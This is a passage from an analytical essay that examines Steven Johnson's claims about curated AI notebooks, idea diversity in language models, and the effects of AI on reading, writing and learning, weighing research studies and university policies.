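Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, ran a careful comparison of this kind. They randomly selected 200 ideas that MBA students had produced in 2021 for a product that college students could buy for $50 or less. GPT-4 produced another 200 in 2023, half from only the instructions given to the students and half from those instructions plus six ideas that had scored well in earlier classes. About twenty college-age people rated how likely they were to buy each product.

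| Source of ideas | Average purchase intent | Ideas in the top 40 | Average novelty rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students (200) | 40.4% | 5 | 40.6% |
| GPT-4, instructions only (100) | 46.4% | 15 | 36.7% |
| GPT-4 with six past ideas (100) | 49.3% | 20 | 36.1% |

Ratings barely changed when GPT-4 rewrote the students' ideas in its own style, so better writing does not explain the difference. But GPT-4's ideas were more like one another than the students' were. The six past ideas are the study's closest equivalent to a curated source. They may have raised purchase intent by about three points, though that difference could be chance, and they did not make the ideas more novel. Six proven successes are an odd collection by Johnson's standards, since he looks for sources that will lead him to unfamiliar ideas.

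The similarity matters more when many people use the same model. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, had 99 people and 99 separate sessions of GPT-4o each propose ten fitness products. They sorted the ideas by type of fitness, psychological need and form of product, which allows 810 combinations. The people covered 208 combinations and GPT-4o covered 89. When each session was given a different fitness entrepreneur to imitate, GPT-4o covered 164. With ordinary characters picked at random, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding, it covered 208, the same as the people.

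Deng and colleagues explain this by the way knowledge is spread among people. A birdwatcher might propose a hiking app that follows the seasonal migration, because much of what she knows is about birds. A model blends what millions of people have written, so separate sessions start from much the same place unless each is given a different character. A notebook of unusual sources could plausibly also vary the starting point, in far more detail than a one-line character. This is the best support in the research for Johnson's insistence on a distinctive collection, although it extends a finding about characters to documents.

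In the same experiment, the character stayed in the context window throughout, and later ideas within a session became more repetitive. A notebook full of Johnson's own books and favourite quotations may likewise keep returning him to his usual themes. The model's ideas became more varied when it wrote short titles first, revised them to be more different from one another, and only then expanded them. Combined with ordinary characters, this method produced more variety than the people did.

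Other studies also found that the way people use AI affects how varied their ideas are. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), people's ideas became more diverse after a model asked them questions. When the model made suggestions instead, their ideas narrowed in a task about unusual uses for objects, but not in one about new products. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) found that AI made student essays better and more alike, but that a different prompt could make them more varied. Johnson's habit of asking for possibilities is the riskier approach, since he is asking for suggestions.

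More varied ideas are not necessarily better, since a model might be leaving out only the bad ones. *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* (2026) tested this possibility on college admissions essays, uses for objects and solutions to problems between people. Human ideas in areas that AI rarely covered did as well as others or better on creativity, quality and effectiveness. The gaps in AI's coverage persisted across 66 models and when people worked with AI. None of these experiments set out to test a user's chosen collection of documents, so Johnson's own method remains untested.

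### Archives as products

Johnson extends the argument from his own notebooks to collections held by experts, companies and towns. An expert could sell access to an AI grounded in the archive of a whole career, which he calls "a new distribution medium" for expertise. A company could put its thousand most important documents in the context window, and the model's knowledge of the company would then rival that of any single employee, even the chief executive. He imagines towns using their records to plan for different scenarios. He also cites research showing that groups with varied knowledge make better decisions, and thinks a model given an organisation's history would add to that variety.

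Some of this already exists. In his public notebook *The Architecture of Ideas*, which holds about 30,000 words, Johnson set the chat to act as a creativity coach. Another notebook accompanies a series for paying subscribers. He compares making these notebooks to preparing a museum exhibit, which visitors explore in their own order. Google's *Try featured notebooks on selected topics in NotebookLM* announced collections from the cardiologist Eric Topol, *The Economist* and others, as well as the complete works of Shakespeare. It also reported that users had made more than 140,000 public notebooks in four weeks. That figure doesn't show how many of them anyone else read, and Johnson gives no sales figures for experts' archives.

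Published notebooks are convenient, but they weaken one of Johnson's own conditions, that the collection be distinctive. If fifty thousand people look for ideas in the same Topol notebook, their ideas may converge much as they do with a plain chatbot. *The Architecture of Ideas* partly avoids this by having readers describe their own projects. Company archives, such as press releases and board minutes, contain only what the company chose to write down. They may give the official reason a product failed but not the real one, so employees who remember it would still need to be involved.

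### Better contexts or stronger models

At the end of the 2024 essay, Johnson suggests that the organisations that gain most from AI may be those with "the most artfully curated contexts" rather than the most powerful models. They might, for example, employ archivists to annotate the company's history so that a model can use it better. Engineers now use the term "context engineering" for the general practice of deciding what goes into a model's context window.

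A direct test would compare a weaker model given a well-curated archive with a stronger model given a careless one, on the same task. The closest evidence comes from the idea studies, whose results on variety favour Johnson. Deng and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-5.6, a much newer model than GPT-4o. They counted how many of 28 categories were covered by the first ideas from groups of ten. People averaged 14.3, GPT-4o 8.7 and GPT-5.6 only 4.2. With ordinary characters, GPT-4o reached 14.1, so a line of context increased variety while a stronger model did not. Terwiesch and colleagues did find that newer models produced more varied ideas, though still less varied than people's. They used a program to turn each idea into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how close together the ideas were. Deng and colleagues criticise this method because differences in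 phrasing also affect the result.

Organisations want more than variety. If one needs an accurate answer from a thousand documents, the strength of the model matters a great deal, as shown by the tests on whole novels, where the model with the largest window scored lowest. Better models also reduce the need for some kinds of curation. For example, a company whose model can search its files repeatedly has less need for an archivist to give it the right passage.

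Johnson's forecast is most plausible where competitors can all buy the same model. Two law firms that subscribe to the same service differ mainly in their files and in the people who use them. But a firm's advantage may come from owning useful records more than from arranging them well. A firm with forty years of well-kept case notes could beat a rival with a small but carefully arranged collection.

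## Whether AI replaces or supports reading, writing and learning

Somebody still has to read the sources in a well-chosen collection, though a language model can summarise them in seconds. In *Machine Readable*, Johnson answers two writers who think people lose something when they let AI do work like this for them.

### Klein and Schiff

The journalist Ezra Klein told the interviewer David Perell that he had found little use for AI in his research. He now thinks knowledge comes from grappling with a text and making connections to it, though he used to imagine readers downloading it like characters in *The Matrix*. Someone who spends seven hours on a book has spent seven hours thinking about its subject, and reading a summary skips those hours. Klein also complains that an AI summary isn't based on what he wanted from the book, so it misses the connections he would have made.

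Johnson agrees with the first point, writing that nothing can replace reading the core primary and secondary texts for a work of history or journalism. He rejects the second as "a failure of UI not AI". In his view, Klein's interface gives Klein no way to teach the model about his interests, whereas Johnson did this by introducing himself at the start of the Gold Rush project.

That is a fair reply to the second complaint, but it doesn't answer the first. Even if a model knew exactly what Klein cared about and gave him a summary full of connections he might have made, he would not have made them himself. A better summary also makes it more tempting to skip the book.

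Stacy Schiff makes a similar objection in her remark about the hot fudge sundae. She calls asking AI for structure a deprivation more than a cheat, meaning that the writer loses something even if the book turns out well. Johnson answers that structure is one of his strengths, so he has no reason to hand it over. That works for him, but a first-time author who finds structure painful has more reason to hand it over and also more to gain from practicing it.

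### Deciding what to read

Johnson says he used the model in his Gold Rush project to find out what was worth reading. Nobody can read everything, especially while still choosing a subject, and scholars have long relied on indexes, jacket copy and quotations in other people's books. He compares the model's account of his sources to jacket copy written for one reader, based on what that reader already knows. He also thinks some documents do not need to be read from start to finish, such as a car manual when the driver has only one question.

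Johnson's case shows why it is hard to sort sources into core and supplementary ones before reading them, and how a model can help. He might have skipped *The Ahwahneechees* if Maria Lebrado had not come up in the model's answer to a question he had thought to ask. But a book whose value lies in a remark that nobody would think to ask about will probably stay among the supplementary sources.

A reader who skips an important book because a model's summary made it sound dull never learns of the mistake, whereas she finds out within an hour of opening a dull book that its summary made it sound important. This is a reason to check the model's sorting occasionally, for example by picking a few low-ranked sources at random and reading them in full. It is not a reason to stop using a model for sorting, since jacket copy has the same fault. Johnson does not report making such checks.

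Johnson says that NotebookLM's citations and full source texts encourage reading. Google could presumably count how often users follow the citations, but he gives no figure.

His later promotion of ebooks fits less comfortably with his reply to Klein. In *Introducing Expert Intelligence*, Johnson says people can read the original articles in his public notebook on creativity, "but more importantly" they can use AI to apply them to their own situation. This doesn't contradict his earlier position, because he had already made an exception for certain advice books, but he now wants to offer three of his own books on the history of innovation, about a quarter of a million words, in the same way. A reader who asks the AI how to organise her working week may get advice from the books without the history that would help her judge it.

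### Berkeley Law and the zero-sum charge

Johnson discusses the same worry about students in *Cognitive Uploading*. Under the default rules at Berkeley's law school, students may not use AI to conceptualise, outline, draft, revise, translate or edit work for credit, or use it at all in exams. They also may not upload course materials, including readings and slides. For research papers, they may use AI only to identify sources, such as cases and statutes. Professors have some freedom to set other rules.

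He contrasts this with the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, who made 110 notebooks for the cases in his constitutional law class. Students added oral arguments and newspaper reports to the notebooks. Johnson's old high school uses traffic-light colours to show how much AI is allowed. Green allows AI at every step, yellow allows it to comment on ideas and suggest edits, and red allows no AI.

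Johnson charges that Berkeley assumes a zero-sum game, in which any use of AI means less thinking. The policy's wording only partly supports this. The school grants that future lawyers may need to use AI fluently, but argues that they also need the skills to direct the technology, assess its output and meet their obligations to clients, and that courses should concentrate on those skills by default. That position is compatible with thinking that AI helps people who already have the skills. Part of the policy is also simply about enforcement. If a paper cites a source that does not exist, the school will presume that the student used AI in a prohibited way.

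The ban on uploading is a better target for criticism. Suppose a student reads a case and then has NotebookLM quiz her on it. When she gets an answer wrong, she presses a button for an explanation with links to the relevant passages. She has done more work than a student who only read the case, and nothing the model wrote goes into her coursework. The default rules still forbid this. Protecting students' thinking is not a convincing reason for the ban, though the school may have others, such as teachers' rights in their materials.

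Cognitive offloading is psychologists' term for handing mental work to a tool or other external aid. Johnson thinks some offloading is harmful, such as having Claude research and write a paper, and some is useful. Search engines, for example, spared people the labour of card catalogues and left them more attention for harder problems. He coined "cognitive uploading", almost as a joke, for using AI to bring new material and questions into one's own thinking. He argues that a ban on AI meant to stop offloading also stops uploading.

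His examples are sensible, but they do not amount to a rule. Whether the person needs the skill they are handing over seems to matter most. A historian loses little by forgetting the Dewey Decimal system. A law student who has AI find her cases loses practice at legal research, which she will probably need. Yet finding cases is the one use of AI that Berkeley allows, and Johnson also counts it as good offloading.

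### The model research paper

Johnson then imagines a student who wants to understand her subject as well as possible, and describes how she should write a research paper:

1. She reads the assignment and plans with the AI which sources she must read in full and which she only needs to consult. She can send an agent to search for them.
2. She reads and annotates all the essential sources, asking the AI about difficult passages. It can draw on the supplementary sources and point her to sections worth reading.
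3. She decides on her approach and drafts an outline. The AI gives feedback, and she asks it what she is missing.
4. She writes the whole draft herself, using the AI to check facts against her sources, suggest other phrasing and follow up new leads.

Johnson's rule of thumb is to treat the AI like a professional researcher, tutor and editor. A student would ask a tutor to test her on the Dred Scott decision but not to do her homework. Johnson asks his editors for help with an outline or an awkward transition, but he would never ask one to write the essay. Berkeley's default rules would allow only the search for sources in the first step.

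The rule is easy to remember, but it assumes that people will consult a model about as often as they consult an editor. A student can consult a model far more often, even asking it to rephrase every sentence. If she accepts most of its suggestions, most of the paper's wording will be the model's, even though she wrote the first draft. Johnson had also written several books before he had AI to consult, while the student is still learning to write.

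It is not clear that Johnson follows the fourth step himself. The chapter list for his interview on Future Around & Find Out includes "Paragraph by paragraph: a new kind of writing" and "Do readers need to know AI helped write it?" The second question would be unlikely to come up if he used AI only to check facts, so AI may contribute more to his prose than he recommends for students. But chapter titles are weak evidence of how he works, and in the essays he mostly describes asking AI for criticism and for material he had forgotten. Even if he does let a model draft paragraphs, that doesn't necessarily undermine his advice, because he already knows how to write.

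Johnson admits that getting students to work this way is harder than describing it. He sees a case for Berkeley's ban on the grounds that most students will have AI write the essay if they get the chance. He calls this view "probably too cynical", or at least premature. He hopes that better design will steer students towards the longer route, but has no evidence yet that it does.

Reports from teachers and students are mixed. In *Is AI Making Us Lazy?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport recalls interviewing students who held long conversations with ChatGPT about their writing instead of having it write for them. This saved little or no time but spared them the moments of hardest concentration. But of two teachers who commented on his post, one estimated that 20% of students generated drafts with AI against the rules, and the other said that many students, if not most, used it in place of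 thinking.

Newport's students are a difficult case for Johnson because they consulted AI throughout, roughly as he recommends, and Newport still thinks they were missing something. Newport compares their use of AI to riding an electric scooter on the marches at a military boot camp.

### Otto's notebook

In the Adjacent Possible essay *Notebooks And The Extended Mind*, Johnson gives a philosophical basis for his belief that tools can deepen thinking. In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that tools outside the head can be part of a person's thinking. They imagined a man called Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he learns in a notebook he carries everywhere. When he hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address in the notebook and walks to 53rd Street.

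A person with an ordinary memory believes that the museum is on 53rd Street even when she is not thinking about it. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto also believed it before he looked it up, because he uses his notebook constantly and it is reliably there when he needs it.

Chalmers is better known for his work on consciousness, but Johnson prefers the idea of the extended mind because it applies to tools people already have. That is a reasonable priority for someone designing a research tool.

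Otto's notebook does not fit easily with what Johnson concedes to Klein, because a notebook can store a belief without giving its owner the understanding that comes from reading. Otto only has to look up an address and act on it. If he copied out all of John Rawls's *Political Liberalism*, Klein's example of a book, he could find any sentence, but he would not therefore follow the argument or notice when a politician's speech conflicted with it.

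Otto also wrote every entry in his notebook himself, after learning it, and he trusts what he finds there. The passages Johnson has highlighted over the years are quite similar to Otto's entries. A book Johnson has uploaded but never opened is not similar, and neither is an answer that a model generates on the spot and that Google advises him to check.

Clark and Chalmers also describe a philosopher who thinks best by writing and develops her ideas as she goes, an example that suits Klein's argument better. If she thinks by writing, she loses some of that thinking when a model writes the draft. This would be a good argument for Johnson's rule that students write every draft themselves, although he does not use it.

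### Experiments on learning with AI

*Is AI making us stupid?*, a short 2026 review by Cash, Kelly and colleagues, distinguishes skills from basic cognitive abilities. Skills such as arithmetic or flying a plane come from practice, and all of them rely on basic abilities such as working memory and selective attention. The review concludes that handing a task over to AI completely will hinder people from learning the skill or cause them to lose it, but that basic abilities may be less affected.

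The clearest evidence on learning comes from a trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025) with nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students in Turkey. A control group practised without AI, a second group used a plain chatbot that would solve the problems for them, and a third used an AI tutor designed to give hints instead of answers. Compared with the control group, practice scores were 48% higher with the chatbot and 127% higher with the tutor. When all the students later took a test without AI, the chatbot group scored 17% lower than the control group, while the tutor group did about as well as the control group.

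The plain chatbot is the shortcut Johnson warns against. The tutor is closer to what he recommends, and its results are good evidence against a strict zero-sum view. But he also believes his approach would strengthen students' skills, and the students with the tutor did no better on the test than those who had worked alone. Their practice scores were much higher, which suggests that how well students do while using these tools may not show how much they have learned.

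Cash and colleagues also describe a study by Melumad and Yun (2025) in which participants learned about a topic using either AI or web search, then wrote advice to a friend without help. Those who had used AI spent less time learning and learned less. Their advice was shorter and less distinctive, and raters found it less helpful. The researchers attribute the difference to Google users having to open links and combine the information themselves.

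This finding supports Klein. It also suggests that the student will probably have a shallow grasp of Johnson's supplementary sources if she knows them only through the AI's answers. It does not count against using a summary to choose a book and then reading the book, because the participants did not do that.

The best-known study of writing, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* from the MIT Media Lab, used EEG to record the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays unaided, with a search engine or with ChatGPT. Newport reports that people writing unaided showed stronger connectivity in the alpha band, one of the frequency ranges of brain waves. The researchers suggest that the others had shifted some of the creative burden to the tool.

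In the final session, the ChatGPT users wrote unaided and the unaided writers used ChatGPT. Those who had begun with ChatGPT showed weaker brain connectivity, and those who had begun unaided showed better recall. This would support Johnson's order of work, in which students read and think for themselves before asking for help, but only 18 people took part in the session, far too few to establish it. Brain connectivity is also a poor substitute for testing what people have learned.

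Newport argues that strain is often a by-product of getting smarter, so removing it defeats the purpose of studying. This is plausible but not always true. In the preprint *Coach not crutch*, Lira and colleagues (2025) found that AI could improve people's writing skill even though they put in less effort. Cash and colleagues cite it as preliminary evidence that people can learn by treating a model's output as an example to emulate. They also cite a study in which people benefited from using AI as a collaborator that gave feedback. These two studies come closest to testing Johnson's third and fourth steps, and their results support his view.

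Skilled professionals can also get worse at their work after they start using AI. Cash and colleagues describe a study of doctors who look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. The doctors found adenomas in about 28.4% of patients in the three months before their clinics introduced an AI detection tool, and in 22.4% of the patients they examined without the tool in the three months after. The study was observational, so differences between the patients might explain some of the drop. Still, it is a reason for experienced writers not to assume that they will keep their skills if they use AI.

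The evidence on basic abilities is more indirect. Training on cognitive tasks mostly improves performance on those tasks and little else, so Cash and colleagues infer that basic abilities are hard to change. But abilities that resist training might still be easy to damage, and Cash and colleagues leave open what years of offloading would do, especially to young children. Their inference also offers limited reassurance for Johnson's purposes, because reading an archive, structuring an argument and drafting a chapter are skills rather than basic abilities.

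None of these experiments followed students through a whole research paper. A direct test of Johnson's workflow would assign some students to follow his four steps and others to work without AI, then have everyone write a second paper without it. Knowing how many of the first group kept to the steps would be just as useful.

### Armchair scholarship

In *Perils of the New Armchair Scholarship*, Cohen (2026) worries about academics who have AI write entire papers. He compares them to nineteenth-century scholars who wrote about the world from their own libraries. But he recommends AI for particular scholarly tasks, and he has built a database of more than two million words of his own writing, mostly to remember and find things, much like Johnson's "Everything" notebook.

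Not everyone accepts that scholars need to do the work themselves. Ian Richardson (2026), writing in *Times Higher Education*, sees the rush to regulate AI in scholarship as institutional self-preservation. His argument is reasonable for research that other people will use, since a patient does not care whether a scientist struggled to find a treatment. It is weaker for students, whose papers exist mainly so that they can learn by writing them.

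Cohen's most useful evidence is an expert's assessment of a report Claude wrote. He had asked Claude for a table comparing child care policies across the United States, using 232 state statutes and regulations. Within minutes, Claude produced a full report with categories it chose, such as the ratio of adults to infants. After a few more prompts, Cohen thought he was close to a decent review article. But his wife, a scholar of early childhood programmes, found the data mostly correct and the conclusions clumsy and too broad. She also knew how child care sites might differ from the written policies.

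That is also a problem for Johnson's more careful method. His student asks the AI what she is missing, but in Cohen's case much of what was missing came from years of experience with the programmes. The student could read all 232 documents, as Johnson would want, and still not know it. She would need to speak to somebody who did, and Johnson's four steps do not include that.

Cohen also quotes Carlo Cordasco of the University of Manchester, who is largely positive about using AI in scholarship. Cordasco suspects that he has become somewhat worse at defending a complex position aloud in a seminar, because AI makes preliminary exploration so quick and easy that he spends less time working through arguments from first principles. This is one person's impression of himself, but the exploration he describes is much like Johnson's quick tests of hunches. AI may therefore weaken the skills of people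 who use it to explore ideas, as well as those who have it write whole papers.
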